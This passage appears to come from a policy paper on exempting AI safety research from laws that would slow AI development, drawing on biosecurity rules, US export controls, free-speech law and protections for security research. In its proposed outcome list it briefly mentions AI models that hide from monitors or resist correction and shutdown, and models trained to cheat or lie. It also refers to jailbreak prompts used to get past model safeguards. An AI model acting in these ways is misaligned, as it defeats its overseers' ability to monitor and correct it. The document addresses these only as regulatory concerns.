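The US government's new policy rests on the view that in some "clear cases" the benefits of research do not outweigh the risks, so nobody should do that research anywhere. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, says the policy will streamline oversight and is not intended to impede basic or applied research. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* describes the aim as balancing the prevention of catastrophes with readiness for biological threats.

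There is also a good argument against relying on lists, because a list can only contain dangers that someone has already thought of. Mirror organisms, for example, would not be on a list of known pathogens. In its 2024 guidance, the US government acknowledged that dangerous research might involve agents or experiments that nobody had listed, and it encouraged researchers to look out for them.

Guidance from the agencies could settle much of the vagueness. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave federal agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to publish it, but also mentions 180 days, which would end in mid-January 2027. As of 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, included several other NIH notices from that month but no guidance on gain-of-function research, and it still described the flagged projects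 as paused. Those that NIH suspended in June 2025 had by then been waiting for about seventeen months.

### An outcome list for AI

An AI law could combine the structure of the 2024 policy with outcomes suited to AI. The list below is a sketch adapted from the biology policies, not a provision of any bill. A project would lose its exemption if experts would expect, with non-trivial likelihood, that it would:

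1. create a new general-purpose model at or near the frontier
2. make an existing frontier model clearly better at general tasks
3. cut the computation needed to train or run capable models by a tenth or more
4. make a frontier model much better at hacking, at helping people build biological or chemical weapons, or at doing AI research without human supervision
5. make a frontier model better at hiding what it does from monitors, or at resisting correction or shutdown

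The fourth and fifth outcomes are the most similar to those in the biology rules. A model that is better at hacking resembles a pathogen that causes worse disease, and a model that hides from monitors resembles a pathogen that tests can't detect. The restriction to frontier models serves the same purpose as the list of agents in the biology rules. With that restriction, a student who trains a small model to lie in order to test a lie detector could see at once that the fifth outcome doesn't apply.

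The third outcome has to apply to projects of every size, since developers can use small models to find training methods that need less computation. The threshold of a tenth is arbitrary, but whatever figure lawmakers choose, they should apply it to a whole programme of work. Suppose each of the company's eighty redesign trials in project 2 cuts the computation by 0.28%. Each cut is far below a tenth, but together they reduce the computation by about a fifth, since 0.9972^80 is about 0.80.

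Reviewers should then judge the risk, as in the 2024 policy. They could ask how likely the resulting model or method is to leave the developer's control, and how much harm it could do if it did. A dangerous model poses less risk if the developer keeps it on a sealed network and deletes it after a week of tests than if it is on a server that hundreds of employees can use.

The law should also leave out the word "seeks", at least for the fourth and fifth outcomes, because safety researchers sometimes create a dangerous ability on purpose to study it.

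### Where the analogy fails

The properties on the biology lists are much narrower than general capability. Almost nobody wants an influenza virus to spread better except to study it, so a rule against making it spread better doesn't affect most of medicine. But companies and their customers want more capable AI models, and the same ability can be both useful and dangerous. Finding faults in a program, for example, helps people repair it or break into it. A list that included every gain in capability would remove the exemption from most work on AI. If the list included only dangerous abilities, it would miss general improvements that also strengthen those abilities.

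Biologists can also use the virus found in nature as a baseline for judging a modified one, and the 2024 policy didn't treat natural viruses as enhanced. Language models have no natural baseline. The obvious substitute is the best model in use, but companies improve on it every few months, so a project that would have produced a frontier model in January might not do so in December. The Covid-19 example shows that a classification in biology can change with circumstances too, but an AI regulator would have to update the baseline far more often.

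Results may also be harder to predict in AI. Virologists can draw on long experience with ferrets and mice. AI researchers can often forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but they are less able to foresee which skills it will gain. It is also less clear which AI experiments are comparable to experiments on mice. If a team trains a model to cheat in an invented card game, the model might cheat only in that game or also in its other work.

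The biology policies count only changes to the pathogen. Under the 2024 guidance, a researcher who alters a mouse so that a virus can infect more of its tissues has not changed the virus's host range. A similar rule for AI would not cover elicitation through prompting and tools, which changes what a model can do without changing the model. Leaving it out might be acceptable for a short test, but not when a company builds the same tools into a product.

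The biology rules' treatment of computational work doesn't carry over well to AI either. Someone who designs a virus on a computer still has to make it in a laboratory, so the government can regulate that step and leave most design work alone. In AI, the gap between studying a model and using the results in training is much smaller, because a new training method is a computer program that other developers can run once they have a copy and enough chips.

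The 2026 policy is mostly a condition on federal funding. It acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take further legislation, and it only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight. Frontier AI companies mostly spend their own money, so an AI law would have to bind them directly. Vague wording would do more harm in such a law than in the policy, because a researcher who misread it could face legal penalties as well as the loss of a grant.

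### Projects that the test sorts wrongly

The test correctly denies an exemption to two projects that a size limit or a purpose test could allow. The training redesign loses its exemption under the third outcome, although each trial is small. The new frontier-scale model in project 6 loses its exemption under the first outcome, even if the company sincerely wants to study alignment.

The outcome test goes wrong most clearly with project 4, the hacking-ability tuning. The company expects the fourth outcome because the project is designed to produce it. If losing the exemption meant a ban, the company would have to release the model without learning the worst that a criminal could do with it. If it meant a review, as in the 2024 policy, the company could still go ahead with suitable precautions. A project that fails the outcome test should therefore be able to apply for permission.

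The published software tasks in project 3 raise a different problem. If the exemption depends only on what the evaluator produces, the tasks stay exempt, even though developers may train on them. The definition of DURC is wider because it covers knowledge and products that others could misapply with little or no modification. Under a similar definition for AI, the evaluator would probably lose the exemption, and regulators would lose a measurement they need. A drafter could include foreseeable use by others but exempt evaluators who share their full tasks only privately.

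If experts expect honesty training to raise a model's general capability by 2 points, they will probably not call the model "clearly better", but they might if they expect a gain of 8 points.

The university group's feature study keeps its exemption because turning its features into a faster training method would take much more than minor modification. That result is probably right. But the test would also have exempted Anthropic's work on induction heads, because few experts in 2022 would have expected it to help researchers design H3.

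## Exempting published research: export controls and free speech

Anyone can look up whether a team has published its results, even when experts disagree about what its project will produce. American export law has long used publication as a test for exempting research, and in January 2025 the government wrote a similar test into a rule on AI models.

### The fundamental research exclusion

US export law covers information as well as goods, so a company may need a licence to send certain technical data abroad. It may also need one to show the data to a foreign employee in its US office, because the law treats that as an export to the employee's home country. Without an exemption, a university group with students from several countries could need a licence to hold its weekly meeting.

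Section 734.8 of the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, exempts technology and software that come out of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations. Research counts as fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish and widely share its results, and if the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". The purpose of the research doesn't matter, and both company staff and professors can qualify.

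The idea comes from National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in 1985. Officials had worried for years that the Soviet military was learning from American universities, but the directive left the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control of federally funded research, the government was to classify it. Universities therefore avoided a vague middle category of research that was unclassified but still restricted.

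A team can lose the exclusion through the terms it accepts:

- If a sponsor can veto publication, the team is not free to publish and its results don't qualify. The sponsor may still check a draft for confidential information that it supplied, or ask for a temporary delay to protect a patent.
- If a contract keeps foreign citizens off the project for national security reasons, the team has accepted a restriction. On government-funded projects, the results can still qualify once the team has satisfied the government's controls and is free to publish.
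- If a company decides to keep its results proprietary, they come back under the regulations.

The loss can be temporary, because results qualify again once all the restrictions on publishing them have ended.

The exclusion covers the results of research but not its inputs. If BIS controlled the weights of a closed model, planning to publish its findings would not entitle a university to share those weights with its foreign students. The exclusion would therefore do little to help safety researchers study the most powerful models.

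A separate provision, section 734.7, covers public information. Technology and software generally fall outside the regulations once anyone can freely get them, for example from a journal or a public website, and freely pass them on. This applies whether or not they began as fundamental research. The university group in project 1 could rely on section 734.8 while it worked and on section 734.7 after it published. The company that redesigned its training could also use section 734.7 by posting its method online.

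### The control on model weights

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the export control list, as entry 4E091. Developers would have needed a licence to send them to anyone in any country, with a licence exception for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. BIS wanted these weights stored abroad only under strict security.

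The entry applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it did not cover models with openly published weights, or closed models less powerful than the best open one. A closed model could therefore drop out of the control without changing. For example, if a company's model scores 70 on a general test and the best open model scores 65, the company needs a licence. If a laboratory in another country then publishes the weights of a model that scores 72, the company no longer needs one.

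This makes sense for an export rule, since guarding a model from rivals achieves little if they can download a better one. In a law meant to slow AI development, the same exemption would work against that goal, because each strong open model would loosen the limit for every company with weaker models.

A developer could also escape export controls on a model by publishing its weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, reports that analysts had described this as a loophole since January 2025 and that nobody had found a workable solution. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that publication can't be undone.

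The government never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and had begun to rescind it. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* concluded that 4E091 had "effectively been removed". But the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it on 19 November 2026.

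The November rule controls chips instead. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. Most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence. These controls restrict who can train large models abroad but don't limit what anyone may study or publish.

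The Commerce Department has also controlled individual models by letter. On 12 June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted those employees and some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the department withdrew the whole order on 30 June.

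It remains unclear whether the order was lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a "considerable stretch" to treat answering a user's questions as releasing the model's technology, because the user never sees the weights or the source code. BIS itself had advised companies since 2009 that remote access to software was not an export. Even so, the episode shows that a safety team can lose access to the models it studies overnight. A plan to publish would not have helped, because the research exclusion doesn't cover the inputs to research.

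### Openness as a test for safety research

Openness is an attractive test because it is easy to check. A regulator can read the contract and look for the paper without having to judge the researchers' motives. The test also suits universities, which mostly publish anyway. Publication also lets outsiders check whether a safety claim is true.

However, export controls and limits on AI development have different aims. Export controls keep information from particular people, so they serve no purpose once everyone has it. A limit on development is meant to slow the growth of capabilities, and publication can speed that growth up. The training redesign in project 2 saves 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP on a run the size of project 6. An openness test would reward the company for publishing the method. If ten developers then each used it on one such run, they would save 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP in total, enough for two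 more runs of that size with the old design.

The test would also exclude much of the safety work inside companies. A company that has tuned a model to be good at hacking should not publish the model, and may have good reasons not to publish its tuning method. The independent evaluator would lose the exemption if it shared its tasks only privately, even though doing so keeps them out of other companies' training data.

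One alternative is to exempt only work that researchers keep closed. Such secrecy has a precedent. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts how physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding results on nuclear fission before the US government asked them to. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Withholding the correct result may have significantly hindered the German programme.

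But AI researchers, unlike the physicists, often don't know which result to hide. A secrecy condition would exclude most university work, and it would let a company hide evidence that its model is dangerous. A university group that promised secrecy to satisfy an AI law could also lose the fundamental research exclusion. If its results were on the control list, it might then need export licences to share them with its foreign students.

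| Project | If results must be public | If results must stay closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feature study | exempt | exempt only if the group gives up publishing |
| 2. Training redesign | exempt if the company publishes it | exempt if the company keeps it secret |
| 3. Evaluation tasks | exempt | exempt only if the evaluator shares them privately |
| 4. Hacking-ability tuning | exempt only if the company publishes dangerous material | exempt |
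| 5. Honesty training | exempt if the company publishes it | exempt if the company keeps it secret |
| 6. Frontier-scale study | exempt if the company publishes the weights | exempt |

A company can make the redesign or the frontier-scale model pass either test by choosing what to do with the results, so neither test can identify safety research on its own. A law could still require exempt teams to show their results to someone outside the organisation. Universities could publish them, and companies could report them to the regulator in confidence.

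Under US export law, researchers who voluntarily let the government review their work before publication keep the exclusion, as long as they release the work in line with that review. An AI law could handle risky results the same way, by offering this option to a team that suspects its findings would make models much stronger.

### Computer code as speech

A compulsory review would be harder to defend, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, including scientific publications. Whether it also protects computer code first became a major issue in a dispute over export controls.

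In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption method called Snuffle. The government treated encryption software as a weapon, so Bernstein needed a licence to publish the code or discuss it freely at conferences. He sued, and a federal district court ruled that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was protected speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also sided with Bernstein but did not extend the protection to object code, which only a machine reads. The panel's decision is influential but not binding, because the court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did.

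Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft agreement, expect courts to protect the algorithms used to train AI models but probably not the weights. Engineers read algorithms and discuss them with one another, but nobody uses trillions of parameters to explain an idea to a colleague. Rozenshtein draws the same distinction in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024).

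Other lawyers disagree. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that language models are "pure speech" because of what they are made of, though it concedes the point is contestable. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot may express opinions that neither its user nor anyone at its developer holds, so it is hard to regard its outputs as one person communicating with another. The Supreme Court has not decided the matter. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system for weights regardless, which seems prudent.

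Protection for code doesn't rule out regulation. Since *Bernstein*, courts have often upheld restrictions aimed at what a program does rather than what it expresses. Mark and Scher cite cases about nuclear reactor simulation software and about files for making untraceable guns. A limit on training a frontier-scale model should therefore be easier to defend than a ban on the university group's paper.

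### Prior restraint and vagueness

A prior restraint is a government order or rule that stops people from publishing something, rather than punishing them afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read the case as allowing a prior restraint only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

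Licensing can also be a prior restraint if people need the licence before they can speak. Courts are more tolerant of it, provided that the system has certain safeguards:

- clear standards for approval and refusal
- prompt decisions
- a right to go to court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

Courts might not require all of these if the system regulates only matters such as when and where people speak, regardless of what they say.

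Drafters must also avoid vagueness. The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a law to let ordinary people know what it forbids, and courts apply this requirement more strictly when the law affects speech. A ban on publishing research that would "significantly" increase capabilities would be easy to challenge, because two competent researchers could read it differently and both might stay silent to be safe.

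Drafters can reduce this risk. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving "training" or "expert advice" to designated terrorist groups, including training in peaceful conflict resolution. It rejected the claim that these terms were too vague, partly because Congress had defined them and the law applied only to people who knew whom they were helping. An AI law could likewise use numbers to define the outcomes it covers and penalise only people who knew their project was likely to produce one.

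### Born secret

The United States already has one law that restricts a whole field of knowledge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category called "restricted data". It covers information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the law treats it as classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even if no official has ever seen it.

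The government tried to enforce this against a magazine in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin still blocked the article, reasoning that a nuclear war could kill everyone and so end their right to speak. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

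A single ruling by a trial judge is weak support for a "born secret" rule on AI. The case concerned a weapon whose effects everybody had seen, and the secret came out anyway. But courts have never struck the doctrine down, and prosecutors rarely test it because a public trial could reveal more of the secret.

### Licensing models and classifying research

Mark and Scher compare two ways the government could restrict dangerous AI. It could require approval before a developer trains or releases a model, or classify research findings so that nobody may publish them. Mark and Scher consider both policies sound but think classification is harder to defend in court.

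The main reason is that enforcing a classification against a private researcher would probably require a classic prior restraint. Marking a paper secret doesn't block its publication. The government would need a court order, and the court would demand evidence of direct and immediate harm. The government had such evidence for nuclear weapons, but for AI, Mark and Scher wrote in 2025, "there has been no demonstration of AI destruction". A judge could accept that superintelligence might be as dangerous as a hydrogen bomb and still refuse to block a paper on training methods, because any harm from it would depend on what many other people did later.

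A system for approving models would face easier legal tests. If a court found that the system restricted speech because of its content, the government would have to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule, but not an imminent disaster. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder* for this, because the Supreme Court didn't require proof that the groups in that case were about to attack the United States. If the court found that the system regulated what models do regardless of what they express, an important interest would be enough. Scher's doubts about classification are more convincing because he has argued elsewhere for broad research bans.

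Approval also has problems, mostly in administrative law. Congress would have to grant the power explicitly, because the Supreme Court no longer lets agencies infer powers of great economic importance from general wording. Rulemaking is also slow. Mark and Scher describe two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and a comment period that usually lasts 30 to 60 days, for a total of as much as 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. An exemption that left its key definitions to agency rules could be out of date before it took effect, so Congress would have to shorten the process, which it has the power to do.

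### The case against restricting research at all

Many people would object to the government deciding which AI research may go ahead. A paper doesn't hurt anyone until somebody builds something with it, and building a frontier model takes a great many chips, which inspectors can find. On this view, the government should regulate the chips and the models and leave ideas alone.

Officials are also bad at telling which ideas will matter. A ban broad enough to have stopped the work on induction heads, for example, would also have stopped a lot of harmless research. Researchers in other countries would carry on anyway. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the United States can't stop frontier AI from spreading through export controls, and a domestic research ban would have even less influence on foreign laboratories. The history of encryption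 suggests that a ban could also prevent beneficial uses. Officials in the 1990s feared that strong encryption would help criminals and enemies, which it sometimes has, but it now also protects ordinary payments and messages.

A regulator could also use its power to restrict research against safety research. A study showing that an approved model deceives its users, for example, would embarrass both the company and the regulator that approved the model. The regulator could delay publication by calling the study's methods dangerous.

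These arguments are strong against secrecy and bans on whole topics, but weaker against limits on experiments. A government that restricts only chips will gradually lose control of capabilities as algorithms improve. Delay can be worthwhile even if someone else eventually makes the same discovery, as the physicists' silence about graphite suggests. Restricting the company's eighty redesign trials would slow improvements in algorithms without forbidding anyone to write about training methods. It isn't settled how far the First Amendment protects experiments, as distinct from publishing their results, but governments already regulate experiments on animals and dangerous pathogens.

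### Exempting by purpose or subject

A law that banned publishing methods for making AI more capable but exempted safety papers would restrict speech by its subject, because an official would have to read each paper to decide whether it was allowed. Courts would apply the strictest test to such a law under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a town's different rules for political and directional signs. An exemption based on the purpose of the research would have much the same problem if officials judged that purpose from what the researchers wrote.

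A court might also strike down only the exemption. Congress banned most automated calls to mobile phones in 1991, and in 2015 it exempted calls to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the government. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court found that the exemption favoured some speech because of its content, so it struck down the exemption and kept the ban. If a court did the same to an AI law, the restriction would apply to safety researchers too.

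A drafter can avoid most of these problems by restricting activities such as training models, and by having the exemption lift those restrictions instead of deciding who may publish. A company that wants to run its honesty training would then be asking for permission to use computers in a certain way. The law could consider the company's purpose, as many laws on conduct do, but the deciding official would still need clear criteria and a deadline, and the company would need a right to appeal.

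Secrecy is easier to justify as a condition of access to someone else's secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a CIA officer's agreement to let the agency review anything he wrote about it. An outside evaluator who receives a company's unreleased weights could agree to a similar review to protect them. The agreement should not let the company suppress the evaluator's conclusions about the model's safety.

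## Exempting by purpose and by who does the work: the rules for hacking tools and security testing

An exemption can also depend on what the work is for or who does it, and export controls on hacking tools use both tests. These controls are a useful precedent because people who defend computers have to study how attackers break in, often with the same tools. Governments took about nine years to write rules that restricted spyware without stopping much of this defensive work.

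### How a control on spyware caught defenders

The Arab Spring drew attention to Western companies whose surveillance software helped repressive governments spy on dissidents. Britain and France responded in 2013 by getting such tools onto the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). The Arrangement is a group of countries, 41 at the time, that agree which weapons and dual-use technologies should need an export licence. Each government applies the lists through its own law, and members can't veto one another's exports (Ruohonen and Kimppa 2019, *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*). A vague definition can therefore have different effects in different countries.

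The 2013 text defined "intrusion software" as programs "specially designed or modified" to escape monitoring tools or get past a computer's protections. The programs also had to either extract or change data, or make a "modification of the standard execution path of a program or process" so that outside instructions could run. Many break-ins work the second way. A program normally carries out its own instructions in order, but an attacker can use code called an exploit to take advantage of a flaw and make the program carry out the attacker's instructions instead.

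Wassenaar controlled the systems and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the "technology" (roughly, the technical information) for developing intrusion software. It did not control intrusion software itself. The apparent aim was to let researchers exchange samples of malicious code while requiring a licence from companies that sold complete spyware systems.

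Security researchers objected well before the United States tried to apply the text. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions … Put Security Research and Defense At Risk*, argued that researchers need to exchange not only samples but also tools that find flaws and generate exploits automatically, which the text controlled. The definition also covered ordinary software. Microsoft's Detours library intercepts running programs and changes what they do, which engineers need for patching, monitoring and debugging. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by modifying how Windows ran. Bratus and colleagues concluded that the definition wrongly equated a technique with one of its uses.

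They proposed instead to control software that performs "exfiltration", which means sending out data without informed permission from the data's creator or the computer's user. Spyware has to do this to be useful, while a debugging tool doesn't. The proposal had difficulties, and they needed several pages to explain why it wouldn't also cover advertising and phone apps. But it began with the harm that governments wanted to prevent, which is a better starting point than a list of techniques.

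In May 2015, the US Bureau of Industry and Security published its proposed rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada and exempted almost nothing except exports for the US government. It expressly covered "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" and penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weaknesses in their own networks by attacking them. The government would normally have refused licences for tools that supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

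BIS received almost 300 comments. Security companies such as Symantec complained that the definition covered products that protect individual computers, because these work by modifying other programs. Researchers feared that the rule would restrict proofs of concept, small programs that show a flaw can be exploited. Without one, a software company may not know which flaws to fix first, because not every flaw is exploitable. Privacy International had campaigned against spyware exports, but its *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* also found that the proposal lacked "strong and clear protections" for research.

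The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal and asked the other 40 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to change the text. They did not agree in 2016, but they did in December 2017. The 2013 wording never took effect in the United States, but by then it had done some harm there. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who advised the American negotiators, told CyberScoop that uncertainty about the rules had led researchers to censor themselves (*The Wassenaar Arrangement’s latest language is making security researchers very happy*).

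### What the 2017 exemptions cover

The 2017 text narrowed the control on software to tools for "command and control" of intrusion software, in place of any tool that operates or communicates with it. It left out products that only deliver basic updates. It also stopped controlling technology that people exchange for either of two activities, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* define for US law:

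- "Vulnerability disclosure" means "identifying, reporting, or communicating a vulnerability to, or analyzing a vulnerability with" people or organisations "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", in order to resolve it.
- "Cyber incident response" means "exchanging necessary information on a cybersecurity incident" with the same kinds of people, so that they can deal with it.

Each definition combines an activity, a recipient and a purpose, and the recipient requirement limits the exemption most. Network administrators, software developers, emergency response teams and the organisers of bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) can all qualify as recipients. A researcher may send a foreign software company the details of an exploit even if neither ever publishes them. But two researchers who compare exploitation methods out of general interest are not covered, because neither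 is responsible for fixing anything. They would have to rely on another provision, such as the exclusion for fundamental research.

Some commenters asked BIS to widen the definitions to cover routine sharing of exploits and work that prevents incidents. BIS declined, arguing that much of this activity, such as describing attackers' tactics or naming a product with a flaw, didn't need a licence anyway.

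Moussouris called the 2017 approach "end-use decontrol" and said that arms-control officials frown on it as "too easy to get around". The negotiators persuaded them with detailed technical examples. In a worldwide attack such as WannaCry in 2017, defenders in many countries pass the attackers' code to one another, and license applications for those transfers would overwhelm any licensing office. A note to the new text preserves governments' right to check whether people who use the exemptions comply with the controls, which gives some protection against abuse.

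### The US licence exception, step by step

The United States issued the revised controls as an interim rule in October 2021. The rule took effect in March 2022 and was made final that May. The 2021 rule drew only 12 comments, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2022). The controls came with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), section 740.22 of the export regulations. The current text, in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, requires an exporter to settle three things.

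1. **Is the item on the list?** The list covers equipment, software and technology connected with intrusion software, and also systems that search the internet traffic of a whole city or country for particular people. It does not cover exploits themselves or anything already published.
2. **Who will receive it, and where?** The answer depends on the country and on whether the recipient is a government body, a favoured user or someone else. The favoured users are US subsidiaries, banks and other financial firms, insurers, and civil health and medical institutions.
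3. **What does the exporter know about its use?** ACE is not available if the exporter "knows" or has "reason to know" that someone will use the item to tamper with or spy on a computer system without its owner's or operator's permission.

The table shows how the second step works for intrusion tools. "Countries of concern" is shorthand for the regulations' Country Group D, which has five overlapping parts. The stricter rules for private recipients apply only in parts D:1 and D:5, which include China and Russia.

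| Recipient | Does ACE allow the export? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in an embargoed country, such as Iran | no |
| Government body in any country of concern | no, with narrow exceptions for police and national response teams in a few places |
| Favoured user in a D:1 or D:5 country | yes |
| Other private recipient in a D:1 or D:5 country | only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| Private recipient in any other country | yes |
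| Government body outside the countries of concern | yes |

A US security company could therefore send a penetration-testing tool to a bank in Shanghai without a licence. It could send the tool to a Shanghai software firm without one only to help fix a flaw or respond to an attack, and it would need a licence to send it to a Chinese ministry. If the bank said it wanted to look inside a competitor's network, the company could no longer use ACE for that sale.

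ACE is less strict about foreign staff than about foreign customers. It lets a company show controlled items to employees of most nationalities in the United States, including Chinese employees who are not acting for their government. An AI law that restricted access to models could copy this provision to avoid splitting up safety teams.

"Government" here includes state-run research institutes, many public utilities and anyone acting on a government's behalf. In one of BIS's examples, an American expert plans to train the security staff of a partner company in a D:1 country. ACE allows this, but the expert needs a licence once the partner invites a few local officials and their consultants.

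For most exporters, though, the exception removes the need to apply for a licence. BIS counted 980 shipments in 2020 in the older product categories that the rule affected. Of these, 120 went to D:1 or D:5 countries and would have needed a licence. The other 860, about 88%, could have been exported without one.

This approach makes the rule complicated. Several commenters expected people to have trouble following it, and the official text still appears to contain a cross-reference error: the opening paragraph cites paragraph (c)(4) for the limits on use, but the bar on unauthorised intrusion is in (c)(5).

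### Closing the route through encryption

Many penetration-testing tools encrypt data or crack passwords, so US law classifies them as encryption products. These have a separate licence exception, ENC, with its own conditions on recipients. When ACE took effect in March 2022, sellers could not use it if they had reason to know that a customer planned a break-in. ENC had no matching rule at the time, so such a seller could add an encryption feature to the same tool and try to export it under ENC.

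The final rule of 26 May 2022 added the bar on intrusion to the ENC exception, as section 740.17(f). It applies to code-breaking products, network penetration tools and automated tools for finding vulnerabilities. Mayer Brown's *BIS Revises Export Controls On Cybersecurity Items Used For Malicious Cyber Activity* (2022) describes this as closing a potential loophole, though BIS did not report that anyone had used it. The change copied only this bar, so the two exceptions still differ on who may receive a tool.

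An AI law with several exemptions could have the same weakness. Suppose it exempts alignment training unless the company plans to sell the resulting model, but exempts evaluations without that condition. A company that planned to sell its model could add a few tests to the project and call the whole project an evaluation. Any condition that disqualifies a project from one exemption should therefore apply to every other exemption the project might use.

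### Protection for good-faith research

People who look for security flaws face legal risks beyond export law, because testing a computer without its owner's permission can be a crime. In May 2022 the Justice Department revised its policy on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. For the first time, the policy directs prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and intended to do, good-faith security research.

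The definition, which the department took from the US Copyright Office, has three parts. The researcher must access the computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw. The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm. The resulting information must be used "primarily" to promote the security or safety of that kind of device or service, or of its users. Looking for flaws to extort money from the owner doesn't qualify, even if the person doing it calls it research.

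The protection is fairly weak, because the policy only guides federal prosecutors and gives researchers no right they could enforce in court. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

The policy also affects people who test AI models through an ordinary account. The department won't prosecute someone just for breaking a public website's terms of service. But if the company sends a clear written demand to stop, the department treats further access as unauthorised, and the tester has to rely on the good-faith provision. An AI company that dislikes a tester's findings can therefore weaken the tester's legal position by sending such a demand.

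Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act also restricts researchers by forbidding anyone to circumvent the technical locks that control access to software. It has exemptions for security research, but in the latest three-yearly review, in 2024, the government refused to add one for research on whether AI systems are trustworthy. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy still counts the decision as a partial win, because the Copyright Office said that several common research methods don't violate section 1201. These include using jailbreak prompts to get past a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests.

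That leaves a gap for research that has to break encryption or another digital lock for a purpose other than security. A team that breaks a lock to find out whether a hospital's AI system discriminates against some patients could face liability, even though it could be exempt if it broke the same lock to look for a security flaw. The next review is due in 2027.

Some companies fill part of the gap by promising not to sue, and HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* offers standard wording. A company that adopts it agrees to waive conflicting terms of service, not to sue or report good-faith researchers, and, if someone else sues them, to confirm on request that they acted in good faith. The wording covers any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so the discrimination study would qualify if the hospital's supplier had adopted it. But the promise can cover only systems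 the company owns or controls, and only research reported while its programme is active.

HackerOne's wording also drops "solely" from the purpose test and lists conduct that may disqualify a researcher, such as withholding findings for payment, doing unnecessary damage, and copying a system or training on it to create a competing product. The last example is useful for an AI exemption because it separates research from product development by what someone does with the system.

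All of these protections concern access to somebody else's computer or software. If a law limited AI training, a tester covered by all of them would still need a separate exemption to train a model.

### An exemption for universities

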